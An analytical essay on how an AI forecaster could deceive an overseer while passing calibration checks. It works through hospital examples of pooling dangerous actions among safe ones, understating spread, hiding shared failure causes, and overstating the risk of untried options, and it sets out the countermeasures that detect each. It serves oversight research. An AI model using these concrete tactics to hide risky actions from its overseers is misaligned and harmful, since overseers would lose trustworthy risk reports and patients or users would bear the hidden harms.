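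Changing the scoring rule does not help, since Bröcker proves that every strictly proper score splits into uncertainty, resolution and reliability in the same way. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. On this score, the honest AI in the example averages 0.141, while the pooling AI and the honest but ignorant forecaster both average 0.168.

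The overseer needs more than the pairs, such as a second forecaster or a description of each action that allows a separate check on each kind of action. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) shows that two calibrated forecasters who pool cases differently can together reveal differences between cases that neither reveals alone.

### The most that a calibrated forecaster can gain

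An AI could deliberately choose the best possible way to pool. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) works out how far this would get a sender who forecasts an event every day for a receiver who acts on the forecasts. The receiver runs a calibration test on the record and takes each forecast at face value as long as the sender passes. If the sender fails, the receiver falls back on a default action and the sender incurs a penalty.

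Jain and Perchet first prove a lemma that calibration allows exactly the "mean-preserving contractions" of the truthful forecasts. These are the forecasts a sender can make by mixing cases together and stating the average of each mixture. Suppose the truthful chance of rain is 20% on half of the days and 80% on the other half. The sender can state 50% every day. It can also state 35% on a mixture of three 20% days to every 80% day, and 65% on the opposite mixture. It can't state 10% and 90%, because the average of any mixture lies between 20% and 80%.

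The reason is short. Let *q* be the truthful forecast and, as before, *p* the stated one and *y* the outcome. Calibration requires E[*y* | *p*] = *p*. Since *q* already contains everything the sender knows about the outcome, the average outcome among cases with the same *p* equals the average *q* among them. The requirement therefore becomes

E[*q* | *p*] = *p*,

so each stated probability must be the average of the truthful ones behind it. Any mixture that meets this condition passes, and anything else fails in the long run.

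Moderate-looking adjustments to forecasts can hide many high-probability cases. Suppose a financial platform's truthful forecasts are 5% and 95%, but it reports 15% and 85%. The 15% forecast is calibrated only if one in nine of the cases that receive it is really a 95% case.

Jain and Perchet's main theorem shows that the highest long-run payoff the sender can get while passing the test equals the value of a Bayesian persuasion problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced Bayesian persuasion in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor trying to convince a judge. The sender publicly commits to a disclosure rule before learning the facts. The receiver knows the rule, works out what each message implies and acts in their own interest. The sender can choose which facts to put behind the same message, but cannot mislead the receiver about what that message means on average. A calibration test allows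 the sender the same freedom without a public commitment, because the probabilities stated in calibrated forecasts are also correct on average.

An AI that maximizes approvals may do best by hiding only some of its dangerous actions among the safe ones. Suppose it has 900 safe actions and 300 dangerous ones. If it is honest, the overseer approves the 900 safe actions. If it gives all 1,200 the same forecast, that forecast must be 7% to be calibrated, and the overseer approves none. The AI gets the most approvals, 1,058, by stating 4.99% for the safe actions and 158 of the dangerous ones, and honestly stating 22% for the other 142. An overseer might find those 142 accurate warnings reassuring, but the AI issued them only because hiding more dangerous actions would have made the shared forecast too high for approval.

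The theorem relies on a few assumptions:

- The process behind the events is stationary, meaning that its statistical pattern stays the same over time. The sender can then count on enough low-risk cases turning up to balance the high-risk ones.
- The penalty is high enough that the sender would rather pass the test than gain from a few large lies and fail it.
- The receiver tests only calibration and has no other way to judge individual forecasts.

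An AI's proposals are unlikely to be stationary, since its tasks will change. However, an AI that picks its own proposals can control the mix of safe and dangerous ones, whereas Jain and Perchet's sender has no control over the sequence of days. Overseers can do the most about the last assumption, by checking more than calibration.

Learning from experience does not replace such checks. Jain and Perchet also consider a receiver who runs no calibration test but adjusts their responses to forecasts to minimise regret, the gap between what they earned and what they could have earned with a better fixed response. The sender can get at least as much from this receiver as from one who tests calibration, and sometimes more.

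### What a tolerance for small errors adds

Real records are never perfectly calibrated, so an overseer has to tolerate some error. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies how a sender who is allowed a fixed amount of expected calibration error can best use it.

Their sender can first choose how to pool, then shift the pooled forecasts away from the truth until the allowance runs out. When the sender's payoff depends only on the forecast and the action it leads to, the sender's best forecasts are too low at the bottom of the range, too high at the top and accurate in between.

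An AI seeking approval benefits from understating risk at the low end of the probability scale. If the overseer tolerates no calibration error, 900 safe actions can hide 158 dangerous ones. If the overseer accepts an expected calibration error of 1 percentage point, the AI can state 4.99% for a group in which almost 6% of the actions lead to harm, and the same 900 safe actions can hide 224 dangerous ones. With enough data, a calibration check could in principle detect the error needed to hide the extra 66, but the other 158 can be hidden without any such error.

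Feng and Tang construct a case in which the receiver does better when the sender is allowed some calibration error than when forecasts must be perfectly calibrated, because the tolerance leads the sender to pool differently. They also give polynomial-time algorithms for finding the sender's best strategy, so computing it would not be a serious obstacle for an AI that knew the risks and the overseer's rule.

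### Why heavier penalties do not force disclosure

An overseer who penalizes miscalibration more heavily to discourage pooling may encourage it instead. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) finds this effect in a model of a platform that recommends products to a customer who cannot see its algorithm. The platform wants to sell as much as possible, but it incurs a penalty, such as damage to its reputation, proportional to the average distance between its stated probabilities and the true ones.

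In one of their examples, a quarter of the products are good and the customer buys only if a product is at least 50% likely to be good. If the platform faces no penalty for miscalibration, it sells nothing. If a message persuaded the customer to buy, the platform would send it about every product, so the customer would have no reason to believe it.

Now suppose the cost is high. The platform can group all the good products with a third of the bad ones, state 50% for that group, and state 0% for the rest. Both numbers are accurate, and the customer buys everything in the first group. That group is half of all the products, so the platform sells twice as many as if it had identified the good ones honestly.

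The cost makes this believable. If the platform added a few more bad products to the first group, say a share ε of its whole range, it would sell ε more, but its miscalibration would rise by ε/2. With a cost of 2 or more per unit of miscalibration, the platform would gain nothing by doing this, so the customer can safely believe the stated 50%. With a cost of only 1, the customer has to turn down half of these recommendations to keep the platform from cheating, and the platform sells no more than it would by being honest. Guo and Shmaya prove that in this kind of game, for a broad class of distance measures, the most a platform can gain in equilibrium never falls as the cost rises. Once the cost is high enough, the platform earns as much as if it could publicly commit to its disclosure rule, which is the Bayesian persuasion value again. The result also holds for a platform that has only partial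 information about its products, as an AI would have about its actions.

With some other distance measures, very small errors carry almost no penalty, and the platform's best strategy is to exaggerate while the customer discounts what it states. Guo and Shmaya suggest that something like this happens in practice. The property website Redfin labels a house a "hot home" if it has at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They tracked 2,150 such homes in Cook County, Illinois, in 2018 and found that only 53.1% had an offer accepted in that time. An ordinary calibration check exposed this discrepancy. Redfin would have passed if it had lowered its stated figure to 53%, or dropped the weakest homes from the list until 70% of the rest had an offer accepted in time, but buyers would still not know which listed homes were most likely to sell.

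Guo and Shmaya contrast their model with earlier ones in which a sender has to name the actual state of affairs and is penalised for each false claim. In those models, a large enough penalty forces the sender to disclose everything. The penalty applies to each case separately, so an understatement in one case cannot make up for an overstatement in another. To penalise an AI this way for stating 4% about an action it rates at 22%, the overseer would need evidence of what the AI knew about that particular action.

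## Understating how widely outcomes may vary

Pooling hides dangerous actions behind an average probability of harm. When an AI forecasts an amount, such as a cost, a loss or the extent of damage, it can also mislead by stating the right average but understating how far the outcome may differ from it. Someone who approves a project because it should cost £1 million, give or take £100,000, relies on both numbers. The margin of £100,000 is harder to check, because one outcome reveals very little about how widely outcomes could have varied.

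### Why the spread can decide

Suppose the hospital's AI proposes 1,000 changes to contracts and equipment. For each one, it forecasts the cost as a normal distribution with the correct mean and a standard deviation of £100,000. The overseer later compares forecast and actual costs and finds that overruns and savings balance out. They would also balance out if the real standard deviation were £50,000 or £500,000, so the overseer can't learn the spread from the average error.

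The overseer needs that information because large losses often do disproportionate harm. The hospital can pay for an overrun of £50,000 from its reserves, but one of £300,000 might force it to close a ward. If every pound mattered equally, the expected harm would depend only on the mean. If harm is instead proportional to the square of the overrun, and the mean overrun is zero, the expected harm is proportional to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. An AI that reports half the true standard deviation then makes the expected harm look a quarter of its real size.

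A fixed limit can make the understatement far larger. Suppose the overseer refuses any change with more than a 1% chance of an overrun above £300,000. According to the AI, that limit is three standard deviations away and the chance of exceeding it is 0.13%, so the overseer approves all 1,000 changes. For 900 of them, the real standard deviation is about £90,000, and the AI's figure is slightly too high, at 1.115 times the real one. For the other 100, the real standard deviation is about £196,000, and the AI's figure is only 0.51 times the real one. Each of these 100 changes has a 6.3% chance of an overrun above £300,000, and the overseer would have refused them all if the forecasts had been honest.

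### Correct coverage at one level

The natural check is coverage. The AI's 90% intervals extend £164,000 either side of the forecast cost. They contain 60% of the outcomes for the 100 riskier changes and 93.3% for the other 900, which comes to exactly 90% overall. An overseer who tests only the 90% intervals finds nothing wrong. Intervals at other levels do show a discrepancy:

| Stated interval | Coverage on the 100 riskier changes | Coverage on the other 900 | Coverage overall |
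|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | 54.8% | 52.0% |
| 80% | 48.7% | 84.7% | 81.1% |
| 90% | 59.8% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 68.2% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| 99% | 81.1% | 99.6% | 97.7% |

The 50% intervals contain slightly too many outcomes, while the 99% intervals miss 2.3% of them instead of 1%. The errors can't cancel at the 99% level because, even if the intervals for the 900 safer changes never missed, the 100 riskier changes would still produce misses on 1.9% of the whole record.

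In general, if a share *w* of the forecasts has a real miss rate of *r*, the rest of the record can hide this at a promised miss rate of α only if

*w* × *r* ≤ α.

An AI that understates the spread less often is therefore harder to catch. If it did so on one change in twenty, the product at the 99% level would be 0.94%, just low enough to go undetected. If it did so on one in a hundred and gave its other forecasts a suitable non-normal shape, coverage could be exactly right at every level out to about 3.3 stated standard deviations, which outcomes should exceed only about once in 1,000 forecasts.

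### What the PIT histogram picks up

A PIT histogram covers all levels at once. If the AI had used 0.51 times the real standard deviation on every change, the histogram would be U-shaped, with 25.7% of outcomes in each end bar of a ten-bar chart instead of 10%.

When only a tenth of the forecasts are too narrow, the ten-bar chart is misleading. Each end bar holds 9.5% of outcomes and each of the two middle bars holds 10.5%. An overseer would normally take this slight hump as a sign that the forecasts are too wide. The excess of extreme outcomes appears only when the chart has many more bars. With 100 bars, each end bar holds 1.6% of outcomes instead of 1%.

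A U shape doesn't prove that forecasts are too narrow, either. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns against the usual reading of a U as a lack of spread. The two biased students in Hamill's example state the right spread, but one forecasts too high and the other too low. When their results are combined, 12.7% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distributions and 12.7% in the highest.

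The PIT histogram still shows more than a single measure of calibration error, which does not indicate whether forecasts are too narrow or too wide. *TORNADO* (2026) compares methods for forecasting a simulated turbulent fluid. Two of them had similar calibration errors, but one had a bell-shaped histogram, which means its forecasts were too wide, and the other had a U-shaped one, which means its forecasts were too narrow. Only the second method is dangerous for an overseer worried about large losses.

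### Testing the number of exceptions

Banks have long had to distinguish a real shortfall in coverage from bad luck. They report value at risk, a loss that they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. A day with a larger loss is an exception. The best-known test comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, and it works for any kind of prediction interval if a miss counts as an exception. For *x* exceptions in *n* forecasts, with a promised exception rate of α, the test statistic is

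2 ln [ ((1 − *x*/*n*) / (1 − α))^(*n* − *x*) × ((*x*/*n*) / α)^*x* ].

The test statistic is zero when the observed rate equals the stated rate, and it grows as the difference between them increases. If the intervals are correct and the record is long, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so analysts often treat a higher value as a failure.

The thousand hospital changes would typically produce 100 exceptions to the 90% intervals, which gives a statistic of 0, and 23 exceptions to the 99% intervals, which gives 12.5. The same record therefore passes at the 90% level but clearly fails at the 99% level. An AI that knew which level the overseer tested could arrange its errors to cancel at that level.

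Testing only at extreme levels makes errors harder to detect, because exceptions are rare there. Kupiec's test at the 99% level would detect the hospital AI's error about 90% of the time with 1,000 forecasts, but only about a third of the time with 250. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) cites Kupiec's figures for a bank that reports its 3% value at risk as its 1% value at risk. The test detects this 65% of the time with one year of daily data and about 90% of the time with two. If profits and losses are normally distributed, the bank sets aside 20% too little capital. If extreme results are more common, as in a *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, the shortfall is 27%.

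A test of several levels together uses more of the record. Pearson's Q test sorts outcomes into ranges and, for each range, divides the squared difference between the actual and expected counts by the expected count. The sum of these terms is Q. For the hospital, the ranges could be as follows:

| Where the outcome falls | Expected count | Typical count | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the 99% interval | 10 | 23 | 16.9 |
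| Between the 95% and 99% intervals | 40 | 35 | 0.6 |
| Between the 90% and 95% intervals | 50 | 42 | 1.3 |
| Inside the 90% interval | 900 | 900 | 0.0 |

Q is 18.8, well above the 5% critical value of 7.8. The overseer no longer has to guess the right level in advance, although nearly all the evidence still comes from outcomes outside the 99% interval.

Campbell compared the Q test with Kupiec's at the 1% level on simulated years of trading. When a bank understated its volatility by 25% every day, the Q test detected it 94.2% of the time and Kupiec's test 79.7%. When the understatement was only 5%, the detection rates were 13.5% and 6.3%.

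The simulation also included three faulty risk models that overstated risk on some days and understated it on others. Both tests did much worse on these. They detected the crudest model, which assumed constant volatility, 33.3% and 25.5% of the time. They detected another, which took its forecasts directly from the previous year's profits and losses, 14.8% and 11.8% of the time. Part of the reason is that this last model was less wrong, but errors in opposite directions also cancel out when a test counts exceptions, whether at one level or several.

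### Exceptions that come in clusters

A count of exceptions does not show the order in which they occurred. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised testing only overall coverage, which can be right even if intervals are too narrow in turbulent periods and too wide in calm ones. If the intervals are right, an exception today should not make one tomorrow more likely. Christoffersen's test compares how often an exception follows another with how often one follows a day without an exception.

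Campbell points out that a bank may find it harder to recover from a cluster of large, unexpected losses than from a somewhat larger number of them spread evenly over time.

Suppose the hospital's 100 riskier changes come consecutively, perhaps because they all belong to a single move to new premises. During that run, 40% of outcomes fall outside their 90% intervals, compared with 6.7% before and after it. Across the whole record, an exception follows another exception about 20% of the time and follows a normal outcome about 9% of the time. Christoffersen's test checks for this difference, and a typical record of 1,000 changes gives a statistic of about 10, above the critical value of 3.84. The test therefore rejects a record that passes Kupiec's test perfectly for the same 90% intervals.

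However, if the 100 riskier changes are scattered at random among the others, the exceptions show no pattern over time. An AI that controls the order of its proposals could scatter the riskier changes on purpose.

The test also detects only one kind of pattern, a link between consecutive outcomes, so it may miss exceptions that tend to recur a week apart. Campbell describes an alternative by Christoffersen and Pelletier that uses the time between exceptions. In one setting it identified a faulty risk model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the original test. But every test of independence has to specify the kind of pattern it is meant to detect, and it will detect other kinds only by chance.

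Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, apply a broader requirement that nothing the forecaster knew beforehand should help to predict an exception, because a good forecast would already have taken it into account. Their version of Engle and Manganelli's CaViaR test uses regression to predict exceptions from earlier exceptions and the stated value at risk. They compared it with other tests on simulated profits and losses modelled on four trading desks at a large bank. For the usual 1% value at risk, CaViaR was the most likely to expose a faulty model in every case, and for one desk it was the only test with a reasonable chance of doing so. Kupiec's test did badly because the risk model copied past losses, which made the model's overall exception rate about right by construction.

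An overseer could add other variables to such a regression, such as the type of action, its size or the system it affects. The regression would then show, for example, if changes that involve a new supplier have more exceptions than others, even if those changes are scattered through the record. It would still average over any differences the variables don't capture. If an AI recognises the riskier changes by some feature the overseer has not recorded, the exceptions can look random.

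### The sizes of the largest losses

An exception test counts a loss just above the limit the same as one ten times larger. But anyone worried about ruinous losses also cares how large the exceptions are. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* sets out a check for both the number and the size of extreme outcomes.

The analyst picks a high limit *t* and first computes the occurrence ratio. This is the number of outcomes above *t* divided by the sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding it, so it should be close to 1. For the hospital's 1,000 changes, it depends heavily on the limit:

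| Overrun above | Number the AI's forecasts imply | Number to expect in reality | Occurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| £164,000 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| £233,000 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| £300,000 | 1.35 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

For size, the analyst takes each outcome *y* above the limit and works out where it falls in the part of its forecast distribution *F* that lies above the limit:

(*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*)).

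These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, like ordinary PIT values. In the hospital's case they would bunch near 1, because overruns above £300,000 exceed that limit by about £82,000 on average, while the AI's forecasts imply an average of £28,000. A forecaster is tail calibrated if, as the limit rises towards the highest possible outcome, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and these values become evenly spread.

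The paper gives an example of a forecaster who correctly predicts how many outcomes will be extreme but not how extreme they will be. Some cases are calm and others volatile, and the forecaster knows how common each kind is but assigns the labels at random. The stated chance of passing any limit is therefore right on average across the whole record. But extreme outcomes usually come from volatile cases, which may well have been labelled calm, so they go much further beyond the limit than forecast.

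Ordinary calibration does not guarantee calibration in the tail, where extreme outcomes lie. The paper compares two statistical corrections to one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 forecasts from 2017 and 2018. Both corrections made the forecasts considerably more reliable overall, but the one based on a logistic distribution still gave heavy rain too little probability. The other used a generalised extreme value distribution, which is designed for extremes, and did well in the tail.

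The logistic forecasts had a continuous ranked probability score about 1% better, so a user who relied on that score would have chosen the worse forecasts for heavy rain. More generally, Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, for any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. The tail calibration paper shows that using several scoring rules together does not help.

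The main practical difficulty is that extreme outcomes are rare. The highest limit in the rainfall study, 15 mm, was roughly the 99.5th percentile of past measurements, so only about 400 of the 81,548 outcomes would be expected to exceed it. An overseer with 1,000 records has far fewer extreme outcomes to check, but can still detect a large enough discrepancy. If the hospital AI's forecasts were right, the chance of five or more overruns above £300,000 would be only about 1%. The actual chance is 79%, though the hospital will have paid for these overruns before the overseer can count them.

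Tail calibration also averages over cases. The paper describes an "optimistic" forecaster whose distributions have too light a tail in every case. This forecaster still passes the overall tail check because the largest outcomes come mostly from the most volatile cases, where the forecasts already allow for very large values. The paper proposes sorting cases by the information available at the time and repeating the check in each group, but this leaves even fewer extreme outcomes for each check.

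All the discrepancies in the hospital's record arise because the AI described a mixture of two kinds of change with a single normal distribution. It could instead have stated the mixture for every change, with a 90% weight on a standard deviation of £90,000 and a 10% weight on £196,000. That forecast is auto-calibrated, so coverage would be right at every level, the PIT histogram would be flat however fine its bars, and the tail would be right too. The stated chance of an overrun above £300,000 would be 0.67%, which is below the overseer's limit of 1%, so the overseer would still approve the 100 changes that each have a real chance of 6.3%. This forecast pools whole distributions, which is no easier to detect from the record than pooling probabilities.

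### Actions that fail together

An AI can also give an accurate probability for each action's outcome but leave out how the outcomes are connected. Suppose it proposes a batch of twenty software changes, each with a 5% chance of failure, so that on average one will fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail is about one in a hundred million. If all twenty rely on the same backup server and fail only when it does, that chance is 5%, though the individual forecasts are calibrated in both cases.

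A weaker connection can also make many failures at once far more likely. Suppose the server has a 1% chance of failing, which would cause all twenty changes to fail, and each change also has about a 4% chance of failing on its own. Each change still has a 5% chance of failing overall, but the chance that ten or more fail is about 1%, nearly a million times higher than if the failures were independent.

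Hidden dependence is a form of understated spread, because the total varies more than an overseer would infer from the separate forecasts. If *n* actions each fail with probability *p* and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

*n* *p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) ρ].

With twenty actions, a correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples the variance. The same factor applies to costs. Twenty projects, each with a standard deviation of £100,000, have a combined standard deviation of £447,000 if they are independent and £762,000 if the correlation is 0.1. If the total is normally distributed, an overseer who assumes independence would put the chance of a total overrun above £1.34 million at 0.13%, but with the correlation it is 3.9%.

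The AI may not have stated anything false here, since it was the overseer who assumed independence. But if the AI knew about the shared server, and the overseer would have refused the batch if they had known about it, the forecasts are misleading by the earlier definition.

The record of individual actions can even be falsely reassuring. Suppose every batch has its own shared cause, so that its twenty changes all succeed or all fail. After 13 batches, there is a 51% chance that none of the 260 changes has failed. If failures were independent, that chance would be less than one in 500,000. An overseer who saw no failures and assumed independence would conclude that the AI's 5% forecasts were far too cautious, and might start reading them as close to zero.

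Dependence also makes calibration tests unreliable, because most of them treat outcomes as independent. After ten such batches, the number of failures is either zero or a multiple of twenty. With its usual critical value and a forecast failure rate of 5%, Kupiec's test rejects all of these results, so it always rejects a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right. *Validation of Default Probabilities* reports that, in practice, ignoring the correlation between borrowers led tests to reject forecasts that were performing well.

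Tests for clusters can still miss exceptions that hit two trading desks on the same day. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest checking whether past exceptions at one desk help predict exceptions at another. But if two desks always suffer exceptions on the same day, and those days are unpredictable, both desks' forecasts can pass. Each forecast is correct for its own desk, but neither covers the danger, which is the two desks' combined loss.

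The overseer therefore needs a forecast for the batch as well as for each action, such as the distribution of the total cost or the probability that ten or more changes fail. If an AI put that probability at one in a hundred million, a single such batch would discredit it. But each batch provides only one outcome, so a record of 1,000 changes contains only 50 batch outcomes. If the shared server has a 1% chance of failing in each batch, there is a 61% chance that it fails in none of the 50 and the record doesn't reveal the problem.

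A forecast of the total also captures only one aspect of how outcomes are connected. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note that calibration is harder to assess for joint forecasts of several quantities than for forecasts of one. The usual approach is to reduce the joint forecast and the outcomes to a single number and check that. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* cautions that extreme values of this number may not be the ones that matter in practice, and leaves a suitable definition of tail calibration for joint forecasts to future work. An overseer can choose a number that suits the decision, such as total cost if the concern is bankruptcy, or the number of systems down at once if the concern is patient safety. A batch of forecasts that passes the check on total cost may still hide a weakness shared by every system in the emergency department, which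 would take them all down on the same night.

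## Forecasts that are never tested because the action was not taken

Pooling and understated spread distort forecasts whose outcomes the overseer eventually sees. But a forecast about an action can be tested only if someone takes the action, and here the forecasts determine which actions people take. An AI can overstate the risk of an option, and if the overseer rejects the option as a result, no outcome will contradict the forecast.

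### The safer method that nobody tries

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 software updates to make, and the AI offers two methods for each. The AI prefers the first method, which has a 3% risk of serious harm, and reports that risk honestly. The second method has a 1% risk, but the AI reports 6%. The overseer picks the first method every time, and about 30 updates cause serious harm, compared with about 10 if the overseer had picked the second.

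The record has 1,000 forecasts of 3% and about 30 harms, so it is calibrated. Unlike a pooled record, it also doesn't hide differences between cases. Every forecast in the record is the AI's honest estimate, and an honest forecaster with the same knowledge would get the same Brier score. Sorting the updates by type would reveal nothing. The AI also doesn't need safe actions to hide a misleading forecast, and could have stated 60% for the second method as easily as 6%.

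*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a set of forecasts observationally correct if it is right about every action that has some chance of being taken, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the others. The AI's forecasts are observationally correct but counterfactually wrong, and a calibration check can only test observational correctness.

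### Why a reward for accuracy is not enough

The AI in the example misleads the overseer because it prefers one of the methods, but a forecaster with no such preference, rewarded only for accuracy, can also have a reason to mislead. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed this with an example that Hudson retells in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025). Action A has a 50% chance of a good result and action B has a 25% chance. The decision maker takes whichever action has the higher stated chance, and the forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it states 20% for A, the decision maker takes B, so the false 20% is never scored. The forecaster's expected score is then −0.56, which is higher because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to forecast than one with a 50%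 chance.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster scores best by leading them to the action they would really prefer. A rule that favoured good outcomes might guarantee this, but the decision maker would first have to specify how good each outcome is.

In the hospital example, a reward for accuracy would favour the safer method, since rare harms are easier to forecast. The expected Brier score is 0.0099 for the second method and 0.0291 for the first, so the AI worsens its expected score by about 0.019 per update when it steers the hospital to the first. But the most predictable action is not always the safest. Hudson describes an intensive care unit where a certain type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it.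 Honest forecasts lead the unit to give extra care, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.16. If the forecaster instead states 90% without extra care and 95% with it, the unit withholds the care, nine in ten of these patients die as forecast, and the expected score improves to 0.09.

Asking for a single forecast instead of one per action creates other problems. Suppose the unit gives extra care whenever the stated risk of death is above 70%. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast above 70% triggers extra care, which lowers the real risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which again means no extra care. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that even if some forecast would be accurate once announced, a different one usually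 scores best. In their simulations, errors above 5–10% were common.

Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast always exists if the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each action and can influence the outcome only through the choice of action. But the usual scoring rules don't reward the forecaster for giving it.

Betting markets have the same weakness. In Hanson's original scheme for decision markets, bets on policies that do not go ahead are void. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and it pays traders for improving on the previous forecast. The last trader knows that the solar figure should be 1/3 and agrees with the wind figure. If the trader corrects only the solar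 figure, the company invests in wind and the trader earns nothing, because the wind forecast has not changed. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company invests in solar, which is the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar figure.

### Trying every option at random

Chen and colleagues prove that decision markets can give every trader a strict incentive to be honest only if every action has some chance of being taken. Their proof compares two experts who disagree only about an action that nobody will take. Both expect the same score from any report, so the same report is best for both, but it can't match both experts' beliefs.

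In principle, each action needs only a small chance of being taken. The decision maker divides each forecast's score by the probability of taking the action, so a score for an action taken one time in ten counts ten times as much. The forecaster's expected total is then the same as if every action had been taken and scored. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly for all the questions if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked carry more weight.

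The hospital could use the second method for 100 of its 1,000 updates, chosen at random. The effect on patients depends on whether the AI's 6% is true:

| Use of the second method | Expected harms if its real risk is 1% | Expected harms if its real risk is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | 30 |
| 100 updates in 1,000 | 28 | 33 |
| Always | 10 | 60 |

If the AI was honest, the trial causes three extra cases of serious harm. It gives the overseer moderately good evidence about whether the AI was honest. If the real risk is 6%, there is a 1.5% chance of at most one harm in 100 trials, so the overseer could treat that result as enough proof that the forecast was wrong. If the real risk is 1%, that result has a 74% chance of occurring, so the trial would miss the lie about a quarter of the time. Accepting two harms as proof too would catch the lie 92% of the time, but would wrongly reject an honest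 6% forecast 5.7% of the time.

A smaller lie would be harder to catch. If the overseer picks the method with the lower stated risk, the AI needs to state only 3.1% for the second method. About 250 trials would then give a 76% chance of catching the lie, with a false alarm rate just under 5%. If the hospital tried the second method on only 1% of updates, 250 trials would take 25,000 updates.

Some actions are too dangerous to try at all. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that they may not know the exact probabilities of their choices, which the scoring method requires.

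Random trials also give the AI less incentive to be honest than the theorem might suggest, because Chen and colleagues assume that experts don't care which action is taken. With scores weighted as they propose, stating 6% instead of 1% worsens the AI's expected Brier score by 0.05² = 0.0025 per update, however often the hospital tries the second method. An AI that values the use of its preferred method more than that will still lie. The trials then help mainly by giving the overseer outcomes to check.

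### Paying for results

Another approach is to reward the forecaster according to the outcome. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. The decision maker follows the recommendation and pays the expert based on both the forecast and the outcome. Since only the recommended action needs a forecast, every forecast is tested. In the basic version, which Hudson describes, the expert's reward is proportional to the value of the result, so the expert earns the most when the decision maker gets the best result.

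Suppose the hospital deducts *F* points from the AI's reward for every case of serious harm. The expected deduction is 0.03*F* with the first method and 0.01*F* with the second, so the AI should recommend the second unless its preference for the first is worth more than 0.02*F*. The overseer can raise *F* until a preference that strong is unlikely. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score to a reward of this kind also gives the AI an incentive to forecast correctly.

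The method is difficult to use because the overseer has to put a value on every possible outcome in advance. If the hospital penalises only serious harm, the AI does best by recommending no updates. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or their ability to report it, and that the forecasts for the other actions may be valuable in themselves. The method also leaves the overseer less to judge, because the AI would use the values people had written down to compare the consequences itself.

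Boeken and colleagues have a second remedy, which removes the advantage of choosing predictable actions. It scores a forecast by an estimate of its distance from the real probability. For a forecast *p* of a yes/no outcome with real probability *q*, two independent trials of the same action, with outcomes *y*₁ and *y*₂, are enough, because the product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) has an expected value of (*p* − *q*)². An honest forecaster expects a perfect score of zero on any action, however unpredictable, and so gains nothing by steering the decision. However, a false forecast about an action that nobody takes still goes unpenalized, so even a slight preference for one of the actions could be reason enough to lie.

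### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each relative to the others. With two, each receives its own proper score minus the other's, so their final scores always sum to zero. The decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action with the best one.

In the hospital example, suppose two forecasters both know the real risks and both state 3% for the first method and 6% for the second. The overseer picks the first method, and each forecaster scores zero. If one of them honestly states 1% for the second method, the overseer switches to it, and that forecaster expects to beat the other by 0.0025 on the Brier score, so the false 6% is not stable. A forecaster also can't gain by making the worse method look better. If it stated 0.5% for the first method, the overseer would choose that method,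 but the forecaster would expect to lose to a rival that stated the true 3%.

A forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision maker towards a predictable action, because an easier forecast raises both forecasters' scores equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports from which no forecaster can gain by deviating alone), the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and all forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

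The theorem doesn't guarantee honest forecasts for actions that nobody takes, although a rival can profit by exposing a large enough error. For stricter honesty, the decision maker can randomise, but only among actions they would be willing to take if they knew the real probabilities, so they never have to risk a disastrous action.

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores, and both assumptions matter for an overseer. If both forecasters are copies of an AI that prefers the first method, and each values that method's use at more than 0.0025 per update, neither has a reason to expose the false 6%.

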